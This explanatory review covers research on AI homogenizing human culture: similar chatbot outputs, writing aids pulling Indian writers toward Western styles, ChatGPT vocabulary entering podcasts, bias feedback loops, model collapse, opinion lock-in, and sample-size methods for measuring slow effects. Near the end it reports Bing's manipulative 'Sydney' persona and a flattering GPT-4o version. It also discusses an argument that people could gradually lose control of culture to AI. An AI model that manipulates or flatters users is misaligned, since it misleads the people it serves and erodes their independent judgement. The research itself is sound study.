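Using a different company's chatbot may not make writing much more varied. When Jiang and colleagues asked models for a description of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". On average, answers from two different models had a similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The researchers suggest that companies may share sources of training data or train on other models' output, but the companies keep the details secret.

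### The dispute over the "hivemind"

Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, drawn from real conversations with chatbots, and ran each request 50 times per model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

Much of this apparent sameness comes from answering the same question, but some of it does not. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two sensible answers to one request share a subject, a language and a format. For a fairer comparison, the paper uses pairs of answers from the original study that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had similarity scores of about 0.7, and 20–32% scored above 0.8.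 In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety.

Neither team knows how varied people's answers would have been. People might also overuse "time is a river", which is one of the oldest metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but they suspected that most of the people they paid had used a chatbot, so they left the results out.

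Their own test did find heavy concentration on this topic. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. Some models replied with several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave just one, the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so answers on other subjects would probably be more varied.

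Users can ask a model for something less typical. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request in five ways, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Every rewording made the answers more varied by most embedding measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that another model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, an increase that could be due to chance, and the share of answers that fitted no clear idea roughly doubled. Some of the extra variety may therefore be in the wording rather than the ideas.

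A prompt also helps only if someone uses it, and most people who want a birthday poem will not think to ask for an unusual one. A company could add such wording to its chatbot's hidden instructions, which would be much cheaper than training a new model. But the answers would be stranger, and nobody has shown that users would like them as much.

### Better stories that resemble one another

Similar output from models matters more if people adopt it. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote unaided, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Writers could not copy and paste the ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories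 without knowing who had received help.

| | One AI idea available | Up to five available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, compared with unaided stories | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (suitability for readers and publishers) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to other stories in the same group, on a 100-point scale | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The increase in similarity is larger than it looks, because the unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points. Access to a single idea moved the average story about a tenth of the way from the least typical unaided story to the most typical. The stories also became more similar to the AI's ideas, so the writers seem to have started from GPT-4's suggestion.

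The stories could be rated more novel even as they became more alike because each rater read only six, two on each setting, and could hardly have noticed that a surprising twist was turning up in dozens of others. The writers could not have noticed either. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but together they produce a narrower range of stories.

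The gains went mainly to people who had scored low on a test of creativity. With up to five AI-generated ideas available, their stories were as much as 26.6% better written and 22.6% more enjoyable, making them as good as those of the most creative writers. A reader who wants one good story might gladly accept stories that are better but more alike, though a publisher choosing from thousands of submissions might not.

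The experiment's findings probably apply more to amateurs working from brief prompts than to literature, because a novelist has many chances to depart from a three-sentence idea. But people now hold long conversations with chatbots and let them write whole passages, which could increase the similarity.

### Indian writers and an American-sounding assistant

Everyone in Doshi and Hauser's experiment lived in the same country. When users come from different cultures, a shared tool may also draw one group towards the habits of another. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English, one each on their favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A random group in each country received suggestions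 from GPT-4o as they typed, much like autocomplete in an email program.

The researchers did not tell GPT-4o to be American or give it the user's nationality. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival.

| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between Indian and American pieces | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of software at telling the writer's country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
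| The same, for the leave requests alone | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |

Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted writing from each country with unaided writing from the other to find out whose writing had changed. AI suggestions brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and American writing 0.12 standard deviations closer to unaided Indian writing.

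The result for leave requests is the most striking, because they don't mention food or film stars that could reveal the writer's nationality. When writers used AI suggestions, the software identified their nationality correctly 60% of the time, and it could have scored 55% by guessing "Indian" every time. Better grammar probably wasn't the only cause, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

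Two descriptions of Diwali show some of the detail lost when people write with AI suggestions. One Indian participant, writing unaided, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who used the suggestions, wrote of family gatherings, new clothes and a time of happiness and warmth, which could almost describe Christmas.

The evidence that people changed what they chose to write about is much weaker. In groups this small, chance could easily produce the differences in the last two rows of the table. The similarity scores are also less certain than their tiny p-values suggest. The researchers compared every unaided Indian piece with every unaided American piece on the same topic and treated the 2,784 pairs as separate observations, although only 53 people wrote the pieces.

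GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context. Giving a tool the user's country might therefore reduce the problem, though the tool might then suggest the same dish, such as biryani, to every Indian user. People who use autocomplete in a browser or email program usually have nowhere to type a request for Indian suggestions.

### Who bears the loss

Indians in that experiment let GPT-4o write 53% of their text, compared with 42% for Americans, but each suggestion they accepted sped up their writing less. Their writing habits also differed more from the model's default, so they had more of their own style to lose.

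Rios-Sialer argues more generally that minorities already appear too rarely in the text that models learn from, and that a model that favours likely answers makes them rarer still. If one nurse in ten in the training text is a man, a model that always describes the likeliest nurse will never describe a man, even though each choice is defensible on its own. Rios-Sialer adds that this also harms the majority, because unusual people and ideas are a source of invention and of warnings about rare events.

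Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the story's opening made the nurse male, same-sex couples became more common. When the opening left room for a male nurse, the model sometimes wrote a contrived continuation that made the nurse a woman. The example uses one prompt and one small model, and it comes from a position paper by a single independent researcher. It demonstrates a stereotype, but it cannot show how much the range of stories available to readers has narrowed.

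The paper is more persuasive on measurement. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity has no meaning until someone says which differences matter, and that the people affected should have a say in this. In the Indian essays, for example, each essay used a wider range of words with AI, so a vocabulary count would have shown more variety even as the essays became more like American ones.

### Chatbots' favourite words in human speech

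Unscripted speech is a better test than writing of whether people have absorbed a chatbot's words, because people can paste those words into writing without adopting them. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that software had classified as spontaneous conversation. They looked for words that ChatGPT inserts unusually often when it edits human writing, such as "delve", "showcase" and "meticulous".

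To estimate how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT, the researchers combined data on other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%) between 13 and 18 months after the release. Across podcasts of all kinds, it rose by only 9%, and in sports podcasts it fell slightly. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by a clear margin.

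By the end of the data, use of "delve" had fallen to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it across all podcasts. People had learned to recognize the word as a sign of AI writing by then, and newer models were using it less. Some less notorious words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their estimates.

People can start saying "meticulous" instead of "careful" without changing their values or their view of the world. In the study of Indian and American writers, the researchers surveyed values to confirm that the two countries differed, not to see whether AI had changed anyone's. The podcasts do show that a few companies' models can alter how people talk without anybody having planned it. The spread of a political phrase, or of a standard way to describe a religious festival, might matter more, but nobody has measured that in speech.

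### What earlier media did

Culture also became more uniform before AI. Yakura and colleagues group chatbots with earlier technologies such as writing, the printing press, broadcasting and the internet. People can converge even without a shared medium. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes experiments in which large, unconnected groups had to invent categories and ended up with surprisingly similar ones.

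Some uniformity is useful. Shared spelling makes a language easier to read, and a request for time off doesn't need to be original. Losing variety is more serious when variety is the purpose, as in fiction, or when one group has to give up more of its own habits than another.

This history is a good reason not to treat every fall in variety as an emergency, but the effect of AI could be larger because a writing assistant helps produce what people write, whereas a newspaper could standardize what they read. If that writing is then used to train later models, those models could make writing even less varied.

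### What lasts without the tool

Neither Doshi and Hauser nor Agarwal and colleagues asked participants to write again without AI, so the effects they found may have ended with the session. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether effects last after people stop using AI. For a week, 61 students did two creative tasks a day, such as listing unusual uses for a brick. Half of them used ChatGPT on days two to six. Everyone worked without it on the first and last days, and again about a month later.

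ChatGPT improved the students' ideas while they had it, but most of the advantage disappeared on the day they lost access. The similarity among their ideas appears to have lasted longer. A month later, ideas from the former ChatGPT group had an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 in the other group, although the two had started almost level at 0.35 and 0.36.

The study is small, and the result after a month comes from one task, on uses for a sponge. The text reports no lasting difference in the quality of ideas, but one table shows a significantly higher novelty score for the former ChatGPT group after a month. The students may also have kept using ChatGPT in their own time after the five days they spent with it, in which case the result does not show what happens once people stop using it. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) gives some support from separate randomized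 experiments, which also found that similarity can persist after people stop using a model, in this case one that had given them strategies for thinking.

People keep using words they pick up from a chatbot for at least a few minutes. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, a slightly smaller gap than the 61% and 17% during the game. People also pick up words from one another in conversation, and an effect after three minutes doesn't establish a permanent habit.

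People who lose access to an AI tool can also do worse at a task than if they had never used it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for 10 to 15 minutes on arithmetic or reading comprehension then did worse without it, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. The experiments measured skill rather than variety, but if the same happens in creative work, people who give up sooner on finding their own idea may settle for one they remember from the chatbot.

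## Feedback loops between people, models and the written record

The experiments on AI writing tools measured a one-time loss of variety. The loss could grow if companies train new models on text that earlier models helped to write, because the new models would then influence the next group of writers. This loop is slower than the one in engagement-based ranking because each round requires a new model. Researchers have good evidence for some steps in the loop but much less for what happens after many rounds.

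### How a small bias grows

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to a model and back. They showed 50 participants 100 groups of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers, and it labeled 65% of 300 new groups "more sad".

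The model exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent as well as slightly biased. When a picture offers few clues, a model does best by giving the more common answer. If the faces offered no clues, always answering "more sad" would match 53% of the training answers, while giving that answer 53% of the time would match only about 50%. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation with artificial answers. A model trained on correct answers, 3% of which they had switched, had a bias of 3 points. Another model, trained on random answers of which 53% were "more sad", gave that answer every time.

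New participants then did the task alongside the model. They gave their own answer, saw the model's and could then change theirs. Before working with the model, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last of six rounds, they had learned the model's bias and 61.4% of their initial answers were "more sad", even though they gave these before seeing its answer for that group of faces.

Three other groups of 50 took part in variations of this experiment.

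| Whose answers participants saw | Whose answers they thought they saw | "More sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | The model's | 61.4% in the last round |
| The model's | Another person's | 55.3% in the last round |
| Other people's | The model's | 54.6% in the last round |
| Other people's | Another person's | 51.5% on average, no significant change |

The bias spread partly because the model's answers were more lopsided than people's, and partly because participants gave more weight to anything labeled as AI. When they disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer 33% of the time, compared with 11% when they disagreed with another person.

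The same thing happened with a commercial image generator and a social stereotype. When Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results were white men. In an experiment with 100 people, some participants saw these pictures, three at a time for a second and a half. They picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of line-ups before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

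An accurate system can improve people's judgement in the same way. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm made smaller errors in their own estimates, and those who worked with a biased one became more biased. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but participants believed the biased one had influenced them less.

The experiments had 1,401 participants in total, but in the main one the loop ran only once, and nobody trained a second model on the judgements of people the first had influenced. A second model might have exaggerated the bias further, but people who worked alone tended to correct their bias towards sad faces, which mostly disappeared after the first round. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the learned bias lasted. It may also be easier to shift a half-second judgement about faces than an opinion about immigration.

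### Model collapse

Models can also degrade by training on one another's output, without any people in the loop. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. A model first loses rare material from the tails of the distribution. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

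The main cause is that a finite sample leaves things out. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. Suppose someone rolls it ten times, never gets a 2, and makes a new die whose odds match those rolls. Neither the new die nor any later die made from its rolls can produce a 2. The chance of missing the 2 in the first ten rolls is about 16%, and every later round brings another chance of losing a number.

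Variety also shrinks when the quantity is continuous, such as height. Suppose each generation of a model draws n samples from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them and passes it on. Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so they make the curve look too narrow. If the model calculates the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by dividing by n, the expected variance after t generations is

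E[σₜ²] = σ₀² · ((n − 1) / n)^t

With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations.

Dividing by n − 1 instead corrects this error and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in any one chain of models still shrinks towards zero. The average stays constant because a few chains with very large variance offset the narrowing in most of the others. With 100 samples in each generation, a typical chain would keep only about 36% of its variance after 100 generations.

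Rare words are the most likely to disappear when each model is trained on the previous model's output. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) derive a formula for the chance that a word survives this process. By that formula, a word that occurs once in the original text has about a 16% chance of lasting ten generations, one that occurs ten times has about an 82% chance, and one that occurs 100 times is almost certain to last.

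Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next generation on that, and so on. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. When later generations trained without any of the original articles, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. By the fifth generation, the model was continuing a prompt about medieval church towers with text about translation into more than 100 languages. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

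### Why keeping human data helps

In the harsher version of that experiment, the researchers discarded all the human text after the first generation. Companies do not have to do this, since the older text still exists. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) examines what happens when each generation's output is added to the original data instead of replacing it.

A simple case shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose each generation estimates people's average height from a batch of measurements, then generates the next batch from its estimate. Every batch adds a random error with variance v. If each generation uses only the latest batch, the errors pile up, and after 100 generations their combined variance is 100v. If each generation uses every batch so far, the newest one makes up a smaller and smaller share of the data. In generation t it is only 1/t of the total, so it moves the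 estimate by only 1/t of its error. The combined variance is

v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

which never exceeds 1.65v, however many generations follow. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* reports a similar limit for linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data. Generating more data in each round also helps, according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), because a larger sample preserves more of what the previous model knew, though at a higher computing cost.

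Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) give the most extensive reply to the warnings in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*. They read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. In one case, two teams looked at the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. One team concluded that the model had collapsed because it counted any increase in error as collapse, while the other concluded that it had not because it required the error to keep growing without limit.

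Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long collapse would take. In the simplest model, the expected number of generations before only one kind of output remains is proportional to the dataset's size multiplied by its entropy. They calculate that, with about a quadrillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text, companies could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. Rare material disappears much sooner, so this is reassuring only about the most extreme outcome.

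Some theoretical work is less hopeful. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is consistent with the proof that errors stay bounded, because a model's error can stay below a limit and still stop falling. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another and suggests that the source of synthetic data matters more than the quantity. A model in such a network can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model that produced the data learned from stable sources. Collapse spreads from models without a stable source.

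The forecast that ordinary web text will soon make new models useless looks wrong, as long as developers keep human data and filter what they add. The loss of rare material is a more realistic concern, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some will be lost. The proofs about accumulating data concern a model's average error, which can stay low even if the model loses its ability to handle a dialect that few people write. Nobody had extended those proofs to such losses when Schaeffer and colleagues wrote their paper.

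Having several different models may slow the loss. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues this and describes knowledge collapse as a continuous narrowing of ideas. But models from different companies already give similar answers to open-ended requests, so a market with ten chatbots may have less variety than people would expect.

Chatbots that search the web can also create a feedback loop without any new training. A model's text becomes a possible source as soon as someone publishes it and a search engine finds it. *RAG Collapse* concerns this faster loop, in which a model's answers lose variety because it retrieves documents it wrote itself. Keeping an archive of human text for training would not prevent this loss of variety.

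### Languages with little text

Losing rare material could do the most damage to languages with little published writing. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that model collapse especially threatens the communities that use these languages, because models already favour the dominant viewpoints in their training data and cost too much for most communities to build themselves.

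Well-intended contributions to Wikipedia could start such a feedback loop. Suppose speakers of a small language have written 1,000 articles for their edition, and an enthusiast who does not speak it adds 9,000 machine translations. If a fifth of the translated sentences are wrong and all the articles are the same length, 18% of the edition's sentences are wrong. In an edition with six million articles, the same contribution would make only 0.03% of the sentences wrong. A developer who wants to support the small language may then train a translation model on its Wikipedia, one of the few large collections of text available. The new model learns the mistakes as correct usage, and the next enthusiast uses it to add more articles.

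Keeping the human originals, which works well for English, would help less here because there are few of them and a developer who does not know the language cannot pick them out. The errors also differ from the random ones assumed in the calculation about average height, which partly cancel out as data accumulate. A translation system that gets a verb ending wrong will probably repeat the mistake in thousands of articles, so adding more of its output only makes the mistake look more normal.

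The figures in this example are invented, and *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* also argues about what could happen, conceding that the real outcome may be better than theory and small experiments suggest. Human languages also pass through a feedback loop, because each generation learns from the speech of the last. In simulations of this process, called *iterated learning*, languages become more regular and easier to learn but can lose fine distinctions. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a mathematical study of simple neural networks, finds that generations of networks that learn from generated data can settle on a well-structured language without continuing to degrade.

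A language can become more regular through use because its speakers find it easier that way, but if a translation system invents the new forms, speakers may have no part in the change. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) draws a remedy from the study of human culture: keeping some people learning directly and checking copies against the world. For a small language, that would mean having fluent speakers who still write in it and have the power to delete bad articles.

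### The lock-in hypothesis

Repeated copying could also affect beliefs. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that chatbots learn people's opinions, repeat them to users with added authority, and then learn the strengthened opinions. *Lock-in* occurs when one set of beliefs, which may be false, becomes dominant and persistent, and the alternatives become marginal or vanish.

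Their formal model has one AI system and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each user regularly makes a noisy measurement of it and consults the AI. The AI forms its view by combining the users' views. Everyone weights the information they receive by the source's confidence multiplied by their trust in that source. The AI's trust in each user is λ₁, and each user's trust in the AI is λ₂.

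The trouble is that users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice, the AI learns from their inflated confidence, and the error goes round again. Everyone ends up confident in a false value if

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

The users' estimates approach the truth when the number of users multiplied by the trust in each direction is 1 or less. This product is the factor by which confidence is multiplied on each trip from the users to the AI and back. With 100 users and trust of 0.11 in both directions, it is 1.21. After 20 trips, the users' initial confidence has grown about 45-fold, while new measurements still arrive at a steady rate. Chance errors in the first few measurements then outweigh everything the users learn later. With trust of 0.09, the product is 0.81, so the initial confidence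 shrinks on each trip and later measurements outweigh the early errors.

For a chatbot with a million users, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would be enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues warn against applying the formula so literally, because people tend to trust each source less as the group grows. The model also leaves out conversations between users and assumes that nobody realizes where the AI's opinion came from. Fact-checking, or an AI that learns from something other than its users, would work against lock-in.

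The researchers tested the idea on opinions in ordinary language by simulating 100 users and an AI authority with GPT-4.1-Nano. The users' starting opinions came from a Reddit debating forum and covered four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The users repeatedly consulted the authority, which summarized their own views back to them. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But because one small model simulated both the users and the authority, the result may reflect how that model revises statements more than how people change their minds.

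### Evidence from chat records

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They used software to extract the concepts in the conversations and arrange them in a tree, with specific ideas on small branches and general ones nearer the trunk. The closer to the trunk two random concepts from users' messages tend to meet, the more varied the messages are. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

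Over the whole period, the variety of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5, so the evidence for a general decline is mixed. A more distinctive test is whether variety started to fall faster after the website switched to a newer version of a model, as it should if new versions feed users' own ideas back to them. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches for which there were data. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for factors such as language and the date. All six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).

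Even if the downward turns are real, a feedback loop may not have caused them. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, including its abilities, its style and what it refuses to discuss, and any of these could change what people ask. The records cannot show that a version narrowed users' messages because it had learned from users. With only three dates, an unrelated event near one of them, such as an election, could also affect the result. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know why the drops occurred.

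Variety in people's messages also may not reliably reflect variety in their beliefs. Someone may ask a chatbot about fewer political subjects because they found it useless for politics, or because they now use it mainly for work. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomized experiments, which chatbot companies could run most easily. Outsiders could run similar experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies, much as researchers have reordered people's social media feeds.

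### Whether culture could drift from human interests

The broadest version of the worry is that culture as a whole could stop serving people. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) builds on an argument by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) that people could gradually lose control of the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over more of the work in each, even if no AI system seizes power.

In this argument, culture is a process of evolution in which stories, habits and values compete to spread. A practice that ruins the community following it tends to die out with that community, which has given people some protection from the most harmful ideas. This protection weakens if AI systems can keep an idea in circulation whether or not it is good for anyone. Sahoo describes three ways AI could take over people's role in this process. It could produce most stories, music and images, choose which of them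 people see, and replace the friends and teachers who help people work out what they value.

Sahoo considers cultural loss more dangerous than economic loss because people may not notice it. People know when they lose a job, but if their tastes and values change, they will judge the change by their new values. Any correction through complaints, boycotts or elections might therefore come too late or not at all.

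Some evidence supports parts of this account. Writing assistants make people's work more alike, podcast speakers picked up ChatGPT's vocabulary, and study participants learned a biased model's judgements. Sahoo's example is "Sydney", a volatile and manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users tried to bring it out, journalists wrote about it, and their articles became potential training data. According to Sahoo, researchers later found that they could readily prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. This suggests that a persona can pass from one model to another through published text. It does not show that Sydney changed human culture, and people did much of the work of spreading the persona.

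Nobody has observed the later steps, in which cultural change stops responding to what people want and then damages politics and the economy. Sahoo claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted election results and eroded trust in institutions across whole societies. The field experiments on social media found modest changes in some attitudes and none in others, which supports a much weaker claim. Critics such as Budak, Nyhan and colleagues think public debate exaggerates the power of algorithms and would reject Sahoo's premise.

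The claim that people cannot notice cultural change is also too strong. Speakers used "delve" less once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Those changes were conspicuous, and Sahoo could reply that gradual ones are harder to resist. But if a lack of complaints is taken as a sign of capture, and complaints as a sign that capture is incomplete, no public reaction could count against the theory. The theory would need evidence that doesn't depend on people's own judgement, such as a measured fall in the variety of what they write or in how often they ask one another for advice.

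Cultural change may also become harder to forecast as AI spreads. Guilbeault and colleagues describe AI as both reflecting and shaping culture, because the models that researchers use to study what people think also help people write and talk. They compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both where a particle is and where it is heading. Researchers can now describe a culture in more detail than before, but Guilbeault and colleagues think the same tools are making its future harder to predict.

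## How to measure a slow societal effect early

If people's tastes and opinions shift along with the culture around them, they may not complain until late, so someone has to measure the change without relying on their complaints. This requires an indicator that changes before the harm is large, and a comparison group that shows what would have happened without the AI system. Every available method misses some effects, and detecting the smallest ones requires more participants than most studies recruit.

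### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a company gives a new feature to n randomly chosen people, withholds it from another n, and later surveys both groups about their opinions. Even if the feature has no effect, the two averages will differ a little by chance. The typical size of that difference, called the standard error, is √(2/n) standard deviations (SD).

Researchers usually call a result significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also want 80% *power*, which means that a real effect of size d would pass this test four times out of five. For that, d has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, so d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n). Solving for n gives

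n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

A trial needs about 1,090 people per group to detect an effect of 0.12 SD, like the one X's algorithm had on policy opinions. It needs 16 times as many, about 17,400 per group, to detect an effect a quarter of that size (0.03 SD), which is roughly what six months of redesigned feeds achieved.

Surveying the same people more than once reduces the required sample size. Most of the variation in political opinion comes from disagreements that existed before the trial, and researchers can remove much of it by adjusting for each person's earlier answer. If the correlation between first and second answers is ρ, the required sample shrinks to (1 − ρ²) times its original size. With a correlation of 0.8, the 17,400 people become about 6,300. Averaging three later surveys instead of using one would reduce the number to just below 4,000, if every pair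 of surveys has the same correlation.

Gauthier and colleagues' X experiment probably benefited from such adjustments. The two groups that revealed the 0.12 SD effect had only 626 and 580 people, but the confidence interval is about a quarter narrower than groups of that size would normally give.

Dropout can cancel the gain. Stray and colleagues' last survey received only 22% as many responses as their first. At that rate, a trial that needs 6,300 people per group at the end would have to start with about 28,000 per group. People who ignore their assignment also shrink the measured effect. In the X experiment, about 85% of participants said they mostly or always used their assigned feed. If the other 15% of each group had used the opposite feed throughout, the measured effect would be 70% of the true one, and the trial would need about twice as many people.

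Repeated surveys are the only instrument here that measures attitudes directly. They also distinguish changes in people's attitudes from changes in who answers. But without random assignment, they cannot show why people changed their minds. Surveys are slow, although Stray and colleagues partly solved this by inserting one of five questions, chosen at random, into participants' feeds each week.

### Long-term holdouts

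A *holdout* is a randomly chosen group from which a company withholds a feature for a long time. Companies already have the tools to run holdouts, but they mostly use them for short tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts three days to three months.

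The experts estimated that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the remaining effect keeps halving every month, a two-week test captures 29% of the final effect and a three-month test captures 88%. Political attitudes might take longer to settle than usage habits.

Experts disagree somewhat about how much a short test can mislead. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, warned that short-term effects do not always predict what happens once users have adjusted. The workshop's experts agreed that effects change in size but thought they rarely change direction. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

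The exceptions that matter most here are changes to content quality. For a random group of users, Facebook removed several quality checks from its ranking, including those that demoted clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. A one-month test would have suggested that Facebook was better off without the checks. All of these results concern business measures such as activity. To detect a change in political opinion, researchers would also have to survey the people in the holdout.

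After introducing its ranking algorithm in 2016, Twitter kept a particularly large random holdout group, including nearly 2 million accounts active each day, on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group to show that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. This is good evidence about what the algorithm promoted, but it isn't evidence about whether readers' politics changed.

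A holdout should begin before a feature launches, or with people who have just joined. If a company takes the algorithm away from long-standing users, it may find no effect because they still follow the accounts the algorithm led them to, as seems to have happened on X. The company also needs to decide in advance what it wants to learn. *SQR* (2018), a paper on how to run online experiments, reports that companies usually left long holdouts running and then ended them without learning anything.

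Comparing only the people who remain on a platform can show an effect that does not exist. Suppose a platform has 50 mild users, who score 1 on a scale of extremity, and 50 stronger partisans, who score 2, for an average of 1.5. If a new feed drives away 20 of the mild users, the average among those who stay rises to 1.63, although nobody has changed their mind. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* discusses this problem, known as survivorship bias. It also discusses the problem of recognizing people by browser cookies, which do not last. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) likewise warns against averages that cover only active users. Researchers can avoid survivorship bias by surveying everyone originally assigned to the experiment, including those who have left.

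### Staggered launches

A company that will not withhold a feature for years may still release it in some places before others, and the places still waiting then serve as the comparison group. Ellis, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, studied English general practices that adopted an online consultation system at different times. Adoption led to slightly more antibiotic prescribing, and the effect grew the longer a practice used the system. This outcome is not political, but it is the kind of small, growing side effect that monitors want to catch.

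Practices choose when to adopt a system, so early adopters may differ from late ones. Assigning launch dates at random avoids this problem. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that with random dates, the standard comparison gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of the effects, though not necessarily the average a monitor wants.

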